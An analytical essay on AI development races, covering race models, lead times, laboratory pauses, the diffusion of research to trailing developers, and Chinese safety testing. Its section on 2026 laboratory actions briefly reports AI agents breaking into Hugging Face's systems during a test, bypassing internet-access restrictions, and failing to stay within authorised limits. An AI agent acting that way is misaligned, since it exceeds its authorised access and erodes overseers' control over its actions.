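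Races are usually more dangerous when luck plays a smaller part in the result, because cutting corners then does more to help a competitor win. The early history of the atomic bomb is one example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. Once the uncertainty fell, the United States spent heavily on the work and went ahead with the first test, although Edward Teller, one of the physicists, had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

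The result on information is also weaker, because it depends on how decisive the race is, measured by m. In one worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when m is above 6, and safer when it is below. Rivals compete less when they discover that they are far apart. Unless the race is very decisive, this benefit outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues think m is likely to be high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one. Larger language models fit that description fairly well, although the sudden arrival of reasoning models doesn't.

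Another of their changes lets the loser's system cause a disaster too, which fits the spread of AI better than the original model does. If both systems matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each side chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's system mattered (unless it was already taking every precaution). Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions, but part of the danger depends on the other side's choices.

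A shorter lead can also make things safer in some cases. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models when states deploy a technology before they know how to limit its risks. It finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state holds back from using a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a larger gap means more risk when enmity is high and less when it is low. Presumably a bitter rival that is far behind sees little to lose by gambling. Whether a narrower gap reduces care therefore depends on enmity, which nobody has measured between AI companies or between the United States and China.

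### A race in the laboratory

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

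The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed.

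The opponent's behaviour was a much more consistent predictor. In the fullest versions of the analysis, an Unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round by 80% to 90%. If laboratories behave at all like these players, a rival's carelessness may do more harm than its closeness in the race. However, the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophes, because the risks each player took fell on that player alone.

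Governments might also accept more risk if the lead were narrow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative seemed to be falling behind a rival. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of falling behind. The claim about officials is a forecast, though, and opposing regulation is much milder than accepting a risk that large.

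### How long a leader can stop

Bostrom's six-month example assumes that a leader with a four-month lead can pause for four months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows that the pause could be considerably longer. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, was studying a pause between two countries, but the calculation works for any leader and follower.

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount a each month. Diffusion, meaning everything it learns from the leader's work, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap G. Its monthly progress is therefore a + δG. If it was keeping pace with the leader before the leader stopped, and the gap at that moment was G₀, its raw lag in months was

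G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀).

Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less and less left to learn from. Diffusion fades, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly by its own research. Let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of stopping. Solving for the time T at which the gap reaches zero gives

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

and dividing this by the raw lag gives

T ÷ raw lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

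The ratio is 1 when the follower learns nothing from the leader, and it rises as the follower depends more on the leader's work.

| u | Share of follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time ÷ raw lag | Catch-up from 4 months behind | Catch-up from 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0 | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 50% | 1.4 | 5.5 months | 8.3 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 2.0 | 8 months | 12 months |
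| 15.8 | 94% | 3.0 | 12 months | 18 months |

Gan takes a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That makes the ratio 2, which gives a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 13% a month. The follower closes 69% of the gap in the first six months after the leader stops and the remaining 31% in the next six. In the same conditions, a leader only four months ahead could finish Bostrom's six months of control work with two months to spare.

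The 80% share for diffusion is calculated from the scenario's two numbers, which are judgements, and nobody has observed the share itself. If catching up from six months behind actually took eight months, diffusion would account for a little under half of the follower's progress.

A research-synthesis tool would presumably raise δ. In the 120-day example it cut the lag to 110 days, making the follower about 9% faster, so a 10% rise in δ is reasonable to try. With everything else fixed, u becomes 4.3 and the catch-up time falls by about 17 days, from 12 months to 11.4. This assumes the tool arrives just as the leader stops. If the follower has already been using it for years, the lead will have settled at about 5.5 months instead of six, and the catch-up time would be 10.9 months.

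In this version of the model, the follower never overtakes a leader that slows down but still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is about a fifth of the leader's normal pace. If the leader moved at half its normal pace, however, the gap would still shrink towards 37% of its old size, and the time the leader could later stop completely before being overtaken would fall from 12 months to less than seven.

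Gan also estimates how much the time would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In a fuller version of the model, in which computing power keeps growing and AI speeds up AI research, a full-speed race between two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research, the chance is 29%. Halving diffusion would let the leader pause for about 15 months and lower the chance to 18%. These probabilities mean little on their own, because the model starts from the scenario's assumption that a leader developing at full speed without a rival has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

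Those benefits also depend on the leader's success ending the danger from the follower, for instance because the leader can then defend everyone against the follower's system. If the follower carries on and remains dangerous, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race and 94% with the pause, so a year of careful work by the leader reduces the risk very little.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

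Anthropic has come close to writing Bostrom's argument into its rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, the company used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect in February 2026. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), and Transformer, in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), reported that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

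That is fairly good evidence that a leading laboratory expects to take extra time for safety only when it has a lead. It is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do. Nobody knows whether it would have kept the old promise under pressure, and that August it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, although it had strong competitors at the time.

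After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press added that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident in its additional safeguards.

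The two-week pause used up about an eighth of a four-month lead, slightly more than the ten days the tool saved in the earlier example. The September pause had no fixed end, and in the race models a developer with a close rival doesn't pause like that. OpenAI may have believed it was further ahead than it looked, or it may have feared lawsuits, regulators and another break-in more than losing its place. All of these pauses followed incidents, which makes the second explanation more likely. None of the race models includes harms of that kind, which fall on a single company long before any final disaster.

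Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This is probably the clearest case of a leading laboratory accepting a competitive loss for the sake of safety. However, an agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI might have held it back even without any concern about catastrophe.

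Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown worth "an extra year or two" in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed outside evaluators inside each laboratory, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to only the first of these on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and matched that commitment, according to the news agency ANI, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

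The models would predict Amodei's choice of what to do alone. An evaluator reduces a laboratory's lead only slightly, but a slowdown of a year or two would eliminate it. Even with a six-month lead and Gan's generous catch-up time, a laboratory that stopped alone would lose its place after 12 months.

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much difference coordination would make. It models three laboratories progressing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule that maximises their joint interests. They go faster when racing because each laboratory gains the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the danger it adds. If one slows down alone, the others slow only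 part of the way, so the risk falls much less than if all three followed the common rule. These figures rest on the same scenario as the other paper, but the reasoning about incentives doesn't depend on them.

In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary agreement with the White House on safety controls and audits. According to Gan's companion paper, the agreement sets no limit on the speed of development and has no penalties. Audits might still make each model safer, but they don't reduce what each laboratory could gain by going faster.

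### Whose lead it is

Both the formula and Anthropic's policy refer to the lead over the closest competitor, which was not a trailing developer in 2026. On 7 September, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at the top of the index. The best open-weight models were some months behind on most measures. With two laboratories level, D is close to zero regardless of what developers further back do. If a research tool brings a third developer from 120 days behind to 110, neither the gap between the first two nor the safety level in the formula changes.

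Near equals also have much less time to stop than the 12 months in Gan's example. In Gan's paper on agreements, a follower that has as much computing power as the leader and relies entirely on its own research catches up from six months behind in 4.4 months, because it has more computing power than the leader had at the same stage. This follower resembles another leading laboratory more than a ten-person team.

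Trailing developers would matter more if one of them caught up with the leaders, as DeepSeek nearly did in early 2025, or if one laboratory moved well ahead of the rest. They would also matter more if the leaders agreed to slow down together, because the time available for safety work would then depend on the group's lead over developers outside the agreement rather than on the gaps between its members.

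If the outsiders are four months behind and get 80% of their progress from the leaders' work, they would catch up about eight months after the leaders stopped. Amodei wants a year or two, so the leaders could stop completely for that long without being caught only if the outsiders stopped too or the leaders cut off much of what the outsiders learn from them. A tool that made diffusion 10% faster would shorten the eight months by about 11 days.

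## The case that wider diffusion need not make AI less safe

A research-synthesis tool that brings trailing developers ten days closer to the leaders makes AI less safe only if the leaders would have spent those days on safety and the knowledge that spreads does too little good elsewhere to offset the lost safety work. There are reasons to doubt both conditions.

### When the nearest rival is another leader

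In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in Tom's Hardware. OpenAI, Google and Meta all had models in between, so a better literature tool for Chinese developers would hardly have changed how long Anthropic could spend on testing.

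One reply is that trailing developers matter once the leading ones agree to slow down together. Amodei argues in his essay that democracies can then slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, chiefly China.

But a longer lead might not make anyone more cautious. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* of asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the demand for a bigger lead comes more from anxiety than from measurements. If that is right, officials would reject a slowdown whether the lead was six months or twelve, and a change of ten days would make no difference.

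Followers may also slow down when leaders do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese developers distil American models, copy proven efficiency gains, train on the same specialised data, and read blog posts about promising techniques. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months of testing, the followers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same. However, they could still learn from spies and from engineers who change jobs.

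By these estimates, China gains about seven months from following the frontier laboratories, and reading research accounts for only part of that. If reading accounted for a tenth, it would be worth about three weeks, and a tool that made it 50% more valuable would add roughly ten days.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, argues that safety measures affect the race too little to decide it. It says America has ten times China's computing power and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. But a year later, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the best Chinese models only six and a half months behind, even though it estimated that America had 16 times the computing power. A month of extra testing would use up 6% of an 18-month lead but 15% of a lead of six and a half months, so safety measures would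 use up a larger share of America's lead than the essay suggests.

### Outsiders who can check the work

Suppose a company announces that a new training method makes its model less likely to deceive users. A university group that understands the method can train a small model the same way, look for situations in which it still deceives, and find out whether the improvement extends beyond the company's own test. Without that understanding, the group has to rely on the company's claim. A research-synthesis tool could help many more groups understand such methods well enough to check the claims made about them.

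Computer security has long relied on outsiders in this way. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how companies and public bodies used to publish data about people with the names removed, believing this protected their privacy. Around the 2000s, researchers identified individuals in data from AOL, Netflix and population registers. Others had voiced doubts before, but only working demonstrations led organisations to change their practices. Researchers also developed differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person.

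Hall and colleagues add the security expert Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people actually study it and developers fix the faults found. Research-synthesis tools can help people study the code, but they can't make a company fix faults or give outsiders access to its models and data. Many AI companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the tests that would reveal faults. A model's behaviour also depends on its training data, so someone who has read every published paper still can't check a claim about data that the company keeps private.

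The knowledge that helps a university check a method also helps a trailing developer copy it, but a research-synthesis tool can save the leader more time on safety work than it takes from the leader's lead. In the earlier example, a tool that tripled reading speed shortened that lead by ten days. Suppose the leader's safety work before a release takes 90 days, including 20 spent reading about known failures and ways to test for them. The same tool would cut that reading by about 13 days, which is more than the ten days of lead lost.

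If the leader's safety work involves more days of reading than the follower's catch-up work, the tools save the leader more time on safety than they take off its lead. Nobody has published either number. Testing and repairing the model probably take up most of the time spent on safety, so the leader could easily save less time than it loses.

### A short lead and the concentration of power

A long lead has dangers of its own. If one company had AI that could break into most of the world's software, and nobody else could match it for two years, the company or a government that controlled it could spend those years spying on rivals and critics. If competitors were four months behind, the company or government would have much less time to do this.

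Pilz and colleagues describe a commercial version of this problem. When a new capability first becomes possible, only the developers that spend the most on computing have it, and they may have a monopoly for a while. They can build the model into products that customers find hard to leave, and so stay dominant after others have caught up.

Diffusion replaces this danger with others. More developers would have to agree to any limit on dangerous uses, and regulators would have more developers to watch. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators have been able to concentrate on a few large companies and would struggle if many small ones in different countries reached the frontier. Who catches up also matters. A Chinese developer that caught up could limit what an American company did to the rest of the world, but it wouldn't protect Chinese citizens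 from their own government.

The argument about power gives little support to research-synthesis tools in particular, because if ten days are too few to affect safety much, they are also too few to prevent a monopoly.

### How far the analogy with computer security goes

Security experts distrust secrecy for reasons that go back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy steals its design. Modern encryption meets this standard, since anyone can read the algorithm and only the key is secret. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a well-built system makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on secrecy because it gives designers a false sense of safety and keeps out people who would have found the faults.

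DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly that a laboratory could hardly count on secrecy to keep competitors behind for the length of a two-year safety programme. A laboratory that hides a failed safety test also leaves others to discover the same fault themselves, perhaps after releasing their models.

Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a cipher should protect messages even after its design becomes public. This is a good reason to make a system robust, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish a training recipe. Laboratories mostly keep training methods secret to stop others from copying their models. Anyone with enough computing power can use a published recipe to build the model without the trained weights, which are the nearest thing to a key.

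*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) makes a related objection to borrowing rules from computer security. It argues that whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether people outside science would have made the discovery anyway. It concludes that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that nobody can assume the same of publishing AI research.

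An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose attackers would find a flaw in a program after 200 days, and its maker needs 30 days to fix it. If a researcher finds it first and publishes at once, users are exposed for up to 30 days. If she tells nobody, they are exposed from day 200 until somebody notices. If she tells the maker privately and publishes after the repair, as is now usual, they need not be exposed at all. Suppose instead that she finds a training method that lets a model design new toxins. People's vulnerability to those toxins can't be fixed in 30 days, so publishing mainly brings the danger forward by up to 200 days.

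Hall and colleagues point out other differences. It is usually fairly clear whom to warn about a software flaw. Someone who finds that an AI model reveals memorised private data could warn the developer, the owner of the data or the people it describes, whose interests may conflict. Publishing the measure a system is built to optimise can also make it easier to game. The same is true of safety tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass them.

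Hall and colleagues say in a footnote that computer security has no counterpart to the fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence. They also mention a suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for AI, because vulnerabilities in both are hard to fix. The lessons of computer security are therefore much more convincing for test results and known faults than for methods of making models more capable.

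### Nine models out of 857

Even if a shorter lead doesn't make the leaders careless, the followers could be less careful. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that China's main AI developers rarely publish safety tests. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found a published safety result for 31 models (3.6%) and a result available by launch for nine models (1.1%).

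SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for a named model, such as how often it produced harmful text or resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass its restrictions). A general statement that the company had tested the model didn't count. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, which leaves 13 that presumably had something vaguer.

The 1.1% figure counts a small variant as much as a flagship. The nine companies released an average of about 95 models each. If each had published full tests at the launch of its most powerful model and nothing for the others, the count would also have been nine out of 857. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how the companies treat the models most likely to be dangerous. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figures for American developers, which release minor versions too.

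More worryingly, it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models.

The count also measures publication rather than testing. *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with the head of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers Chinese rules that require tests before deployment. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says that companies held models back for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. Companies still have to run and submit many tests, but most of the effort goes into political and social content. A model could pass all of those tests and still be very good at breaking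 into computers.

CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, does test for other risks. In July 2025 it published an evaluation of 15 models from three companies, and its tests have found serious safety and security risks. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Outsiders can therefore learn that some Chinese models have failed, but often not which ones to avoid.

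Trailing developers also differ from one another in safety. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight software, in which MiniMax M2 and Claude resisted every jailbreak. A version of Kimi K2 resisted 42%, and one of the Qwen models resisted 32%. These are older models, and one vendor's tests are modest evidence, but the results suggest that a developer can trail in capability without trailing in every kind of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers.

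The leading companies don't set a very high standard either. The institute's previous *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed no Chinese company in the top three, but its reviewers thought that Chinese rules on content labels and incident reports made firms there more accountable in some respects than Western firms. They also found a persistent gap between what companies promise in their safety frameworks and what they do. The 2026 edition recommends reversing "the backsliding on pause commitments" and criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids staff to disparage the company.

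Chinese companies may become more careful. Thorbecke (2026) argues in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* that they are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. But they could take more care without slowing down. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy, says China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem (*China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Trivium China).

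All of this concerns large Chinese companies. The ten-person team might be less careful than any of them, but it is much less likely to train a model that could cause a catastrophe. A university group may never release its model. The danger from careless followers therefore comes mainly from a few companies with a lot of computing power, which depend least on a literature tool.

### Time to prepare defences

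Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers that spend most on computing will usually discover dangerous abilities first, because such abilities probably require high performance. Until trailing developers reach the same level, the leaders can study the danger, warn governments and use their stronger models for defence. They could, for example, search widely used software for weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them.

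Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, shows how long this period might be. Its skill at hacking raised serious security concerns in the spring of 2026. ChinaTalk reports that IAPS, an American think tank, expected a Chinese model to match Mythos in February 2027, while a co-founder of Zhipu AI promised one by the end of 2026. 80,000 Hours suggests that, as a general rule, anything worrying in the best American models will appear in Chinese ones about six months later.

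Losing a few days of this period could matter more than it seems. Suppose defenders have 1,000 weaknesses to repair and can repair five a day. In 180 days they repair 900 and leave 100. If a tool helps the followers arrive ten days earlier, the defenders leave 150, which is 50% more. The harm would grow by less than 50% if they repaired the worst weaknesses first.

The leaders may not discover dangers early enough to help. They may notice a dangerous ability only after they have released the model, and a follower may find some dangers first, because not every dangerous model is large. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which needed about a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-3, and expect similar biological tools to be useful for designing weapons. A small team that knows the literature well could build such a model without approaching the frontier in language models.

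Some attacks may also have no defence. Even with an excellent protein model, defenders might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to restrict the spread of abilities that strongly favour attackers. The case for wider diffusion is weakest for these abilities.

### What tool builders and laboratories could do

There are more effective ways to hold back trailing developers than changing a literature tool. Tom's Hardware reports that limiting processor rentals and improving defences against distillation could increase the lag of Chinese models from between three and six months to as many as nine. This is an estimate, but even three more months would be nine times the ten days in the example.

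Tool builders and laboratories have four main options.

| Option | Whom it would slow | Substitutes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave machine-learning papers out of a tool | People with no other tool, such as students | Web search, rival tools, open agents | Safety researchers lose the same papers |
| Restrict access to approved users | Groups that can't pass the checks | Open agents and free indexes of papers | Checks on everyone, some wrongly refused |
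| Favour safety uses | Nobody directly | None needed | Subsidies, and some help to capabilities |
| Publish safety findings but withhold capability methods | Developers that rely on papers | Distillation, hiring, rediscovery | Outsiders can check less |

Leaving out machine-learning papers looks like the worst of these. The reinforcement learning that makes a model better at mathematics can also teach it to refuse dangerous requests, so a filter would have to classify each paper by its purpose. Suppose that 100 of the roughly 12,000 papers at the main conferences in a year would help a trailing developer, and that a filter classifies 90% of papers correctly. It blocks 90 of those 100 and 1,190 of the others, so about 93% of the papers it blocks are harmless. The developer can still find the 90 useful papers with another search engine.

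Restricting access makes more sense for agents that run experiments than for tools that only read, because the open substitutes for those agents are weaker. One proposal, described in a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, includes making AI models refuse work that would accelerate AI research. If laboratories applied this rule to customers but not to their own staff, it would widen their lead without slowing progress at the frontier. It would also stop a university from using an agent to reproduce a safety result.

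Favouring safety uses avoids the problem of substitutes because it doesn't require withholding anything. A tool builder could give safety researchers free access, index reports of AI failures and track which safety results others have reproduced. These measures would also help a trailing developer, but mostly to make its model safer.

Governments would find it no easier than tool builders to decide which ideas to restrict. Caputo considers laws modelled on the secrecy rules for nuclear research, which classify some knowledge as soon as anyone produces it. He expects such controls on AI research to fail before long. Officials wouldn't know which ideas to restrict, researchers would have to register possible breakthroughs, and a government could abuse its power over what researchers may say. Other developers could also work out the ideas for themselves. He would reserve restrictions for a few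 extremely dangerous subjects.

He suggests that patent buyouts, in which a government buys the rights to an invention, might control some dangerous advances while still rewarding their inventors. But a patent normally describes the invention publicly and applies only in the countries that grant it, so a buyout would do little to stop a developer elsewhere.

China is attempting something similar. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 items, many related to AI, to its list of controlled technologies. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies had to start registering such exports at once, although it wasn't clear what counted as exporting a model. If the final rules discourage Chinese developers from releasing weights and detailed reports, trailing developers elsewhere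 will lose one of their best sources.

A laboratory's most promising policy is probably to publish its safety findings and withhold the methods that mainly make models more capable. It could describe how it tests whether its models help with biological weapons, which safeguards failed and how it repaired them, but keep private the data mixture and settings for its largest training run. A trailing developer with a research-synthesis tool could then adopt the tests within days, if it wanted to. The laboratory would have to keep some test questions private so that nobody could train models on them.

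Under this policy, a laboratory could hide embarrassing results by calling them capability secrets. Independent evaluators with access to the unpublished work could check for that. They could also tell governments about dangerous abilities before the details become public, much as security researchers warn a software maker before publishing a flaw. Trailing developers would still find many of the withheld methods by experiment, but they would have the leaders' safety tests from the start.
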